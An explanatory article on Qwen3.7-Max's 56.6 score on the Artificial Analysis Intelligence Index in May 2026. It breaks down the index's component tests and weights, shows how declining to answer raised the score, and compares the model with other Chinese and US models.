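# Qwen3.7-Max's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, May 2026, and how Chinese and US models compared

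## What was reported about Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026?

The Chinese technology group Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, in May 2026. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, gave it 56.6 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests on a scale from 0 to 100. Alibaba Cloud (2026), the group's cloud computing arm, reported on 26 May that this score placed the model fifth in the world and first among Chinese models, ahead of Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, the flagships of three other Chinese labs. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher.

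On its model page, *Qwen3.7 Max*, Artificial Analysis now marks the model as deprecated and recommends Qwen3.8 Max. In November 2026, Alibaba unveiled another flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

### The release

Alibaba presented Qwen3.7-Max on Wednesday 20 May at its cloud summit in Hangzhou, alongside new chips and cloud infrastructure, according to Shen's report *Alibaba unveils new Qwen model, custom chips* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Artificial Analysis gives the release date as 19 May. TechNode (2026) wrote at the launch that developers would soon get access through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its answers. By 26 May, when Alibaba Cloud held a conference in Singapore, the model was available there on Model Studio, the company's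 platform for developers.

Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, *Qwen3.7*, is mostly about agents, which are set-ups where a model works through many steps with tools, such as a command line, instead of giving a single answer. In the main demonstration, Alibaba asked the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. The chip came from Alibaba's own T-Head unit and was not in the model's training data. The model started with a description of the task, the existing code and a script for measuring results, but no documentation for the hardware. Over about 35 hours it made 1,158 tool calls and tested candidate code 432 times, and the final version ran ten times as fast as the reference code. Alibaba gave other models the same task and reported speed-ups of 7.3 times for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for Kimi K2.6 and 3.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

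*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that this was an internal test that no independent benchmark had confirmed. The test also covered only one task, run on Alibaba's own hardware. It is decent evidence that the model can keep working on a long job, but much weaker evidence about how the four labs compare.

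### Tokens, reasoning and weights

Qwen3.7-Max reads and writes only text. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account in one request, is 1 million tokens. A token is the unit in which models read and write, roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Artificial Analysis equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. *Qwen3.7-Max, China’s latest top model*, a news brief from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the window is four times as large as the previous version's. Alibaba charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

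Qwen3.7-Max is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps tend to help on hard problems, but they take time and are billed as output. GLM-5.1, which can run with or without reasoning, takes 28.5 seconds to start an answer with it and 9.6 seconds without it, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.1*. Qwen3.7-Max reasons at length even for its class, and it produced about 97 million tokens during the index's tests, well above the average.

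Many labs let users choose how much a model reasons by picking an effort setting, such as medium, high, xhigh or max. One model can get quite different scores at different settings, so Artificial Analysis can list it in several rows of its ranking. At launch, Alibaba took the slightly unusual step of recommending, for its own reasoning tests, an opening instruction that told the model its effort was set to xhigh.

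A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training that determine what it writes. If a lab publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. People can use a closed-weight model only through its owner's service or a host the owner licenses. Qwen3.7-Max has closed weights, and Alibaba has not disclosed its size, architecture or training data.

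Keeping the weights closed was a change for Alibaba, which had built Qwen's reputation on open releases. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, the company has kept its top Qwen models closed since late 2025 while still publishing weaker ones, such as Qwen3.6-27B. The article linked the shift to turnover in the Qwen team's leadership and a wish to earn revenue from the best models. The other three Chinese labs in the comparison all published their weights. Qwen3.7-Max was the highest-scoring Chinese model in May 2026, but Kimi K2.6 remained the highest-scoring one available to download.

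### The score

Artificial Analysis announced in a post on X that Qwen3.7-Max had scored 56.6 on its Intelligence Index, 4.8 points above its predecessor, Qwen3.6 Max Preview, which scored 51.8. The post survives in a copy on the aggregator traeai, titled *Qwen3.7-Max just landed at 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis added that Alibaba still trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but had never been closer to the frontier. The Qwen team shared the post and credited better scientific reasoning, agentic work and coding, along with fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

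At the end of January, Alibaba's flagship was Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 40 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), behind DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 at 42 and Kimi K2.5 at 47. Alibaba went from there to 56.6 in less than four months. All these figures are from version 4.0 of the index. When Artificial Analysis introduced that version at the start of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, another article in The Batch. Qwen3.7-Max scored more than five points higher than that in May and ranked fifth.

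| Model | Developer | Weights | Intelligence Index v4.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | OpenAI, US | closed | 60.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | Anthropic, US | closed | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google, US | closed | 57.2 |
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | Alibaba, China | closed | **56.6** |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (high) | Google, US | closed | 55.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | open | 54 |
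| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | DeepSeek, China | open | 52 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai, China | open | 51 |

Only three models rank above Qwen3.7-Max in this table because it gives each model one row and omits OpenAI's older GPT-5.4. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* gives GPT-5.4 a score of 57. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranked Alibaba's model fifth or seventh, depending on how one treats the effort settings.

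The bottom three scores in the table are rounded. OraCore's *Chinese Open-Source AI Models Now Set the Pace*, a weaker source than the others, gives 53.9 for Kimi K2.6 and 51.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both match the table when rounded. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, also from The Batch, gives 51 for GLM-5.1, and Open Source For You also puts it three points behind Kimi K2.6. The missing decimal doesn't affect its rank. These scores can't be compared with those from later versions of the index. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 43 on version 4.1 in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

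The developers in the table are very different kinds of companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude, and Google's DeepMind division makes Gemini. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud group, and Qwen is one of its many businesses. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up whose main product is Kimi. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap reasoning model. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models.

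They were also releasing models so quickly that any ranking was short-lived. Over eight days in April, Artificial Analysis published articles on Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 models. Two of the four headlines were about a new leader, one for open weights and one overall.

### "First in China" on two rankings

At the summit on 20 May, Zhou Jingren, Alibaba's chief AI architect, said that the model outperformed every other AI model in China. The Chinese technology site ChinaZ, in *阿里发布千问旗舰模型Qwen3.7-Max* (2026), attributed the model's first place in China to Arena, a ranking in which people pick the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Six days later, the Singapore statement based the claim on the Intelligence Index instead.

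Arena records which answers people prefer, while most of the index's tests check whether a model got something right or finished a task. Because the two rankings measure different things, first place among Chinese models on both supports Alibaba's claim more strongly than first place on just one.

Alibaba's own test results are less informative. The launch announcement reports a score of 80.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 80.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Several of the other tests it lists are internal to Alibaba. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing test, the company corrected tasks it considered faulty and ran all the models on the revised set. This may well have improved the test, but it makes the results hard to compare with anyone else's. The text also compares Qwen3.7-Max with Opus 4.6 rather than Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7,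 which had been out for a month.

### Who runs the index

Artificial Analysis exists because of problems like these. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started it as a side project in 2023, when Hill-Smith was building a research assistant for lawyers and couldn't find anyone who independently compared models on quality, speed and cost. The site opened in January 2024. Hill-Smith recalled in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that they soon gave up on the labs' published scores because each lab prompted its models differently. Google had once given 32 worked examples per topic to Gemini 1.0 Ultra to get a score above GPT-4's on a general-knowledge exam. Artificial Analysis decided to run every test itself, in the same way for every model.

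Developers choosing a model can therefore compare scores that one party produced under the same conditions, alongside measurements of price and speed. This also appeals to corporate buyers, few of whom could afford to repeat the tests. Artificial Analysis says it has covered more than 500 models and over 100 providers that host them. Labs watch the index because their customers do, and Alibaba Cloud built a press statement around it, which is a sign of the index's standing. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Bloomberg and the US Federal Reserve among those that have publicly cited its work. Simon Willison, an independent developer whose blog many programmers read, keeps a tag for its work on his site.

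The website is free. The company earns its money by selling businesses subscriptions to standard reports on questions such as whether to rent chips or pay for a hosted model, and by running private tests for companies that build AI. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that "no one pays to be on the website", but part of the revenue comes from the industry whose products the company ranks.

Its investors also have ties to that industry. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross supplied the seed round through their AI Grant programme. Other investors include Adam D'Angelo of Quora, Andrew Ng, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. According to a job listing on Standout, the company has raised $3.5 million in total. The listing also links Friedman to Meta and D'Angelo to OpenAI, which both have models in the ranking. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, whose newsletter, The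 Batch, disclosed the investment when it covered version 4.0 of the index. Another investor, Shawn Wang, conducted the Latent Space interview, which is the fullest public account of the company's independence.

None of this is evidence that anyone has manipulated a score, and the known ties are to American firms, so they give no particular reason to suspect favouritism toward Alibaba. The more practical worry is that a lab could supply a specially prepared model for testing, since labs sometimes give Artificial Analysis private access to a model that may differ from the one customers get. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis has what it calls a mystery shopper policy, under which it opens accounts that labs cannot trace to it and reruns the tests on the public service. Hill-Smith said that the company tells labs about the practice and that none has objected, because each wants to be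 sure its competitors cannot cheat.

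## How was the score of 56.6 put together?

Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of the index from January to June 2026. It sorted the ten tests into four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general), each worth 25% of the total, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Every result enters the index as a number between 0 and 100, but 50 points on one test can mean something quite different from 50 on another.

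Three of the ten benchmarks were new that year. VentureBeat reported in January that Artificial Analysis had replaced MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition maths) and LiveCodeBench (programming) with GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, because the old tests no longer separated the best models. The top score fell from 73 to about 50, which left room for later models to improve.

Artificial Analysis gives each model instructions but no worked examples. On several tests it runs every question more than once and averages the attempts, so a model that solves a problem once in five tries gets a fifth of the credit. Reasoning models may write up to the limit their developer sets, which was 64,000 tokens per answer for Qwen3.7-Max.

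### The agent tests

GDPval-AA covers office work. OpenAI created the GDPval tasks with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average, and Artificial Analysis runs the 220 that OpenAI has made public, which span 44 occupations in nine industries. The model gets a command line and web access, and has to produce what a professional would hand in, such as a report, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. It works through Stirrup, an open-source program from Artificial Analysis that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, and it has up to 100 turns per task. Stirrup gives models that accept images a tool for viewing them, but Qwen3.7-Max doesn't accept images, so it had to lay out its slides without seeing them.

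A slide deck has no single right answer, so Artificial Analysis grades by comparison. A language model (by May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) looks at two submissions for the same task, without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. The results of many such comparisons determine each model's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Artificial Analysis set GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000 as the reference point. On 3 June, Qwen3.7-Max had a rating of 1546 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*.

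A rating like that can't go straight into an average of percentages. To convert it, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000:

(1546 − 500) / 2000 = 0.523, or 52.3 points out of 100.

Artificial Analysis set the scale so that any rating of 500 or below gives 0 and any rating of 2500 or above gives 100. Qwen3.7-Max's 52.3 is its position on that scale, not the percentage of tasks it completed.

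The other agent test, τ²-Bench Telecom, comes from Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service. The model plays a support agent at a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer. Both can take actions, so the model sometimes has to talk the customer through a fix instead of making it itself. The test has 114 problems with phone service, mobile data and picture messages, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. The grade depends on the final state of the simulated phone, such as whether its mobile data works, and not on the quality of the conversation.

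Qwen3.7-Max scored 94.7%, which corresponds to 324 successes in 342 attempts. The simulated customer was an older Alibaba model, Qwen3 235B. Artificial Analysis picked it partly because open weights let the company keep using the same version for every model it tested.

### The coding tests

In Terminal-Bench Hard, the model has to complete tasks using a command line. Researchers at Stanford University developed the tasks, and Artificial Analysis uses 44 from the hard subset. They include modernising a COBOL program, recovering a password, installing Windows XP and playing the text adventure Zork. The model gets credit for a task only if it passes all of the automatic checks for that task. An attempt ends after 100 rounds of planning and acting, two hours or a million input tokens, whichever comes first.

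With three attempts per task, the whole test consists of 132 attempts. Qwen3.7-Max's score of 50.8% means that it succeeded in 67 of them.

SciCode is closer to ordinary programming. The model writes Python code for problems from scientific research, which SciCode splits into smaller steps. The full collection has 80 problems and 338 steps. For each step, the model gets background notes from a scientist and the code for the earlier steps. A program then runs the new code and checks the results. Each step counts separately, so a model earns credit here for solving part of a problem.

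Qwen3.7-Max got 48.8%. This score, like other models' scores, may be slightly too low because version 4.0 stopped any program that ran for more than 60 seconds. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds in September, explaining that it had been marking some slow but correct code as wrong.

### The science tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It covers mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images, so Qwen3.7-Max's text-only input didn't lower its score on this test. The model must give an explanation, a short final answer and its confidence. Another language model then checks whether the final answer matches the official one. In version 4.0 of the index, this is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Qwen3.7-Max got 38.1%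 right, or about 820 questions.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. It includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A program grades each answer by reading the letter the model gives at the end. Guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3.7-Max scored 92.3%, which leaves very little room for improvement.

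CritPt, at the other extreme, uses unpublished problems written by more than 50 physicists from over 30 institutions. According to VentureBeat, they are comparable to the warm-up projects a professor might give a junior graduate student. Artificial Analysis runs 70 of them, five times each. The model first works through the problem, then puts its answer into a fixed format (a number, a formula or a piece of code) that a server can check automatically.

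These answers are hard to guess, and scores are low. GPT-5.2 led the test in January with 11.5%. Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.4% in May, with 47 correct solutions in 350 attempts.

### The general tests

AA-LCR (long-context reasoning) tests whether a model can work with a lot of text at once. It has 100 questions, each with a set of documents totaling about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 150 pages. The documents include company reports, government consultations and legal texts, and answering requires reasoning across several of them. A language model again compares the answer with the official one. In version 4.0 that grader was Qwen3 235B, the Alibaba model that also simulated the customer in τ²-Bench Telecom.

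Qwen3.7-Max scored 69.0%. Artificial Analysis later corrected 16 of the 100 official answers, so the May figure could be a few points too high or too low.

IFBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether a model follows precise instructions for tasks such as counting, formatting and rearranging sentences. It has 294 prompts, which Artificial Analysis runs five times each. A program checks the responses and ignores small slips, such as an extra opening line or stray asterisks. Qwen3.7-Max scored 80.5%.

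AA-Omniscience contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software engineering. The model can't look anything up, but it can decline to answer. A grader model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The index uses two separate results from this test, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it did not get right. Qwen3.7-Max had an accuracy of 30.1% and a non-hallucination rate of 77.1%.

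### The total

The category weights for version 4.0 are public, but most of the individual test weights are harder to find. VentureBeat reported two of them, 6.25% each for accuracy and non-hallucination on AA-Omniscience. The other weights in this table are a reconstruction that gives each of the four categories 25% and reproduces the published score.

| Test | Category | Score | Weight | Points added |
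|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Agents | 52.3 | 16.7% | 8.72 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Agents | 94.7 | 8.3% | 7.89 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Coding | 50.8 | 16.7% | 8.47 |
| SciCode | Coding | 48.8 | 8.3% | 4.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Science | 38.1 | 12.5% | 4.76 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 92.3 | 6.25% | 5.77 |
| CritPt | Science | 13.4 | 6.25% | 0.84 |
| AA-LCR | General | 69.0 | 6.25% | 4.31 |
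| IFBench | General | 80.5 | 6.25% | 5.03 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | General | 30.1 | 6.25% | 1.88 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | General | 77.1 | 6.25% | 4.82 |
| **Total** | | | **100%** | **56.6** |

Many combinations of weights could produce 56.6, so the match alone is weak evidence. The weights of the next version, 4.1, are better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) published them in full when it announced that version in June. The updated Terminal-Bench counted for 16% and SciCode for 8%, while Humanity's Last Exam counted for 12% and the other two science tests for 6% each. These are the same proportions as in the table, two to one in coding and two to one to one in science. In the general category, AA-Omniscience has half of the 25%, and splitting the other half evenly gives AA-LCR and IFBench 6.25% each.

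The split between the two agent tests is the least certain part, because version 4.1 used 20% and 14%, which is not two to one. It also affects the total most, because Qwen3.7-Max's scores on the two tests are so far apart. The total would be 58.3 with equal weights for GDPval-AA and τ²-Bench Telecom, and 57.4 with the proportions from version 4.1. Neither matches the published 56.6 unless another weight also differs.

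The Elo conversion for version 4.0 is also an inference. In August, when version 4.1.1 was in use, Artificial Analysis's home page gave the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000 for the GDPval-AA part of the index. Artificial Analysis now gives the same formula, with limits at 0 and 100, for AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work. Machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka also uses it to rebuild category scores for version 5.0. Nothing suggests that version 4.0 used a different formula, and this one fits the total.

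The Elo rating used in the index could still differ slightly from 1546. A model's rating keeps shifting as new models join the comparisons, so Artificial Analysis freezes the value for the index when it first evaluates the model. The 1546 is from two weeks after the launch. A difference of 12 Elo points would change the total by 0.1.

Given these weights, a model can gain one point on the index by improving by 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench Hard, 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, 16 on GPQA Diamond or 120 Elo points on GDPval-AA. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond would have added only 0.5 points to Qwen3.7-Max's index score, and a perfect score on τ²-Bench Telecom only 0.4. These two tests supplied nearly a quarter of its total, but they could account for little of the gap between it and any other model that also scored above 90% on them.

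Qwen3.7-Max lost most of the missing 43 points on the harder tests. It lost about 8 points each on Terminal-Bench Hard, GDPval-AA and Humanity's Last Exam, and more than 5 on CritPt. By category, it averaged 66 on agents, 64 on general, 50 on coding and 45 on science. The science average is low mainly because CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam are so difficult, and the agent average is high because τ²-Bench Telecom has become easy, so the averages don't mean that the model was worse at science than at office work.

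### Where the extra 4.8 points came from

With the same weights, the 4.8-point gain over Qwen3.6 Max Preview can be traced to individual tests.

Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard each added about 1.15 points, together almost half of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of correct answers rose by about nine percentage points, or roughly 200 questions. On Terminal-Bench Hard, the success rate rose by about seven percentage points, which is only about nine more successes in 132 attempts. Each of those successes adds almost 0.13 points to the index, more than 20 times as much as a correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam.

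CritPt added about 0.6 points. The success rate on its very hard problems roughly tripled, from around 4% to 13.4%, but the test has a low weight. GDPval-AA has a high weight but added only 0.35 points, because the Elo rating rose by just 42, from 1504 to 1546. With that lead, the grader should prefer the new model's work to the old model's in about 56% of direct comparisons.

AA-Omniscience added 0.86 points. The other five tests (τ²-Bench Telecom, SciCode, GPQA Diamond, AA-LCR and IFBench) together added the remaining 0.7 or so.

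The split mostly supports the Qwen team's explanation of the gain. The evidence is strongest for science, where CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam together added about 1.75 points and test quite different things. The evidence for agentic work depends heavily on Terminal-Bench Hard, which requires many steps with tools even though the index counts it as coding. The improvement in office work was modest. The claim about hallucinations is also correct, but the model's accuracy on the same test fell.

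### Fewer answers, more points

On AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.7-Max answered 30.1% of the questions correctly, down from 37.7% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview, while the hallucination rate fell from 44.2% to 22.9%. Both changes are closely tied to the drop in the share of questions attempted, from 67.3% to 48.0%.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. Qwen3.7-Max failed to give a correct answer on 69.9% of the questions and gave a wrong one on 22.9% of those, or 16.0% of all questions. By the same calculation, the older model gave a wrong answer on 27.5% of all questions.

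| | Qwen3.6 Max Preview | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.7% | 30.1% |
| Wrong | 27.5% | 16.0% |
| Partly correct | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Not attempted | 32.7% | 52.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 44.2% | 22.9% |
| Points added to the index | 5.84 | 6.70 |

The first four rows add up to 100%. The figure for partly correct answers is the attempted questions minus the correct and wrong ones.

On the 6,000 questions, the new model gave about 460 fewer correct answers and about 690 fewer wrong ones, so it lost about two correct answers for every three errors it avoided.

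The index scores this as an improvement because accuracy and non-hallucination have equal weights:

Points = 6.25 × (accuracy + 1 − hallucination rate)

For Qwen3.7-Max this is 6.25 × (0.301 + 0.771) = 6.70. The drop in accuracy subtracted 0.48 points and the lower hallucination rate added 1.33, for a net gain of 0.86.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Omniscience Index, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. Declining to answer carries no penalty, and a score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. Qwen3.7-Max also improved on this index, from about 10 to 14. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports the same score of 14 and says the model had the lowest hallucination rate among the frontier models tested, partly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

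The two measures differ in how strongly they discourage guessing. On the Omniscience Index, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The Intelligence Index is much stricter, because a wrong answer raises the hallucination rate and that rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. If *a* is a model's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate, one more answer raises the score only if its chance of being correct is greater than

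1 / (2 − *a* − *h*).

For Qwen3.7-Max, this threshold is 1 / (2 − 0.301 − 0.229), or about 68%. If the model had answered an extra batch of questions and got 60% right, its Intelligence Index score would have fallen.

A model that declined every question would have an accuracy of 0% and a hallucination rate of 0%, and the formula would give it 6.25 points. Qwen3.6 Max Preview got over a third of the questions right and earned less, 5.84 points. Google's models also earned less when version 4.0 of the index came out. VentureBeat reported that the two most accurate models in January, both from Google, answered 54% and 51% of the questions correctly but had hallucination rates of 88% and 85%, which works out to about 4.1 points each.

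By a rough estimate, almost half of Qwen3.7-Max's 0.86-point gain came from simply declining more questions, rather than from declining the right ones. If Qwen3.6 Max Preview had withheld answers at random until its attempt rate was also 48.0%, its accuracy would have dropped to 26.9% and its hallucination rate would also have been 26.9%. It would then have earned 6.25 points, 0.41 more than it actually did.

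The other half suggests a real improvement. When Qwen3.7-Max attempted an answer, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 56% for its predecessor. It seems to have held back more often on questions it would have got wrong. But the figures could also reflect a change in what the model knows, since the two models may not have answered the same questions.

For many uses, this is a better model. Someone who asks about a drug dose or a filing deadline may not notice a wrong answer, but if the model declines, they know they have to check. Software built around the model can run a search when it declines, but can't easily do that when it confidently gives a false answer. A general index can reasonably give credit for declining over answering wrongly, and counting only correct answers would encourage labs to train models to guess.

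Giving fewer wrong answers doesn't mean that Qwen3.7-Max knows more than the older model. It also gives about eight fewer correct answers per 100 of these questions, which is a real loss to a customer if the answers are easy to check or a wrong guess does little harm. The drop in correct answers doesn't mean it knows less, either, because AA-Omniscience lets models decline questions, and Qwen3.7-Max may have been able to answer some of those it declined.

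Artificial Analysis soon changed how much credit it gives for restraint, which is a matter of judgement. Version 4.1 weights accuracy at 8% and non-hallucination at 4%. With those weights, the same shift in behaviour would have added about 0.24 points instead of 0.86.

Alibaba would still have led in China without Qwen3.7-Max's improvement on AA-Omniscience. With its predecessor's results on that benchmark and everything else unchanged, the model would have scored about 55.7. Its lead over Kimi K2.6, the next Chinese model at 54 points, would have shrunk from more than two and a half points to less than two. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 55.3, would also have stayed behind, so Qwen3.7-Max would have kept its place in the overall ranking.

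## How did the other Chinese labs score?

In May 2026, five other Chinese labs had models within about seven points of Qwen3.7-Max on version 4.0 of the index. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai were the three rivals Alibaba named. The other two were Xiaomi, which makes smartphones and electric cars, and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up. All five had published their models' weights. At the end of April, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the index were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

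### The five rivals

| Model | Lab | Released in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window (tokens) | Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | Alibaba | 19 May | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1 million | **56.6** |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | 22 April | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 1 million | 54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 256,000 | 53.9 |
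| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million | 51.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April | 744 billion | 40 billion | 200,000 | 51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 18 March | 230 billion | 10 billion | 205,000 | 49.6 |

The scores without a decimal are rounded, so MiMo V2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were effectively tied.

All five rivals are mixture-of-experts models, which have many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of the five, uses about 3% of its parameters for each token.

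Memory also depends on how precisely a lab stores each parameter. Z.ai's GLM-5, which is the same size as GLM-5.1, takes up about 1,490 gigabytes, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has more parameters but takes up only about 595 gigabytes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It is smaller because Moonshot stores most of the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. Kimi K2.6 has the same size and format.

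Model size doesn't explain the order of the scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6 and scored more than two points lower. MiniMax-M2.7 has about a seventh as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro and was only two points behind it.

The labs had also improved at different speeds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored ten points higher than its predecessor, V3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). Xiaomi's score rose from 41 with MiMo-V2-Flash to 49 with MiMo-V2-Pro in March, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026). It reached 54 a month later.

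GLM-5.1 was a much smaller step, scoring one point above GLM-5. In late April its Elo rating on GDPval-AA, the test of office work, was 1535, compared with 1402 for GLM-5. With the weights worked out above, that difference is worth 1.1 points on the index, so better office work could account for the whole gain.

MiniMax's M2.7 was the oldest of the five models. The company announced it in March and published the weights on 12 April, as Çelebi (2026) reported. M2.7's successor, M3, came out in June and scored 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026).

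The scores in the table are for the models with reasoning on. A copy of the ranking from 31 May, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), lists most of these models a second time with a much lower score, apparently for use without reasoning. GLM-5.1 has 44 in those rows, Kimi K2.6 43, DeepSeek V4 Pro 39 and MiMo V2.5 Pro 36. If those scores are for use without reasoning, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the best of the four for quick answers, and MiMo depended on reasoning the most.

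Alibaba's model also reasoned more briefly than its closest competitors. It generated 97 million tokens during the index's tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro generated 190 million and Kimi K2.6 used around 160 million for reasoning alone, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026).

### Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

Three of China's largest internet companies also had models on the index, but none was near the top. In lmlearning.cn's copy of the index, the best model from Tencent, which owns WeChat, is Hy3-preview, with a score of 42. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, scored 34 with Doubao Seed Code. The search company Baidu scored 29 with ERNIE 5.0, below Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 32.

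ByteDance's score is probably a poor measure of its best model. Doubao Seed Code is a coding model, as its name suggests, and the copy lists no general-purpose model from the company. Artificial Analysis can rank only models it has tested, so "first among Chinese models" means first among the Chinese models on the index.

Some less famous developers did better than Baidu. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and InclusionAI's Ring-2.6-1T each scored 38, and JT-35B-Flash, from the state-owned phone company China Mobile, scored 36.

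### Test by test

Artificial Analysis gave score ranges for the three leading open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on three of the hardest tests. The models scored 34–36% on Humanity's Last Exam, 4–12% on the physics test CritPt and 43–46% on Terminal-Bench Hard. Qwen3.7-Max scored above all three ranges.

Scores on individual tests are available for three of the rivals. *Kimi K2.6*, a page from the model-hosting company Doubleword, lists Kimi's results on every test except CritPt. *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort)* and *MiniMax Models*, pages from two model catalogues, each list seven results. The last column of the table converts Qwen3.7-Max's lead over Kimi K2.6 on each test into index points, and a minus sign means that Kimi was ahead.

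| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 | Lead over Kimi, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 50.8 | 44 | 46.2 | 39.4 | +1.13 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 77.1 | 60.7 | 6 | 66 | +1.02 |
| GDPval-AA | 52.3 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 50.7 | +0.52 |
| IFBench | 80.5 | 76 | 76.5 | 75.7 | +0.28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38.1 | 36 | 35.9 | 28.1 | +0.26 |
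| GPQA Diamond | 92.3 | 91 | 88.8 | 87.4 | +0.08 |
| AA-LCR | 69.0 | 70 | 66.3 | 68.7 | −0.06 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 94.7 | 96 | 96.2 | 84.8 | −0.11 |
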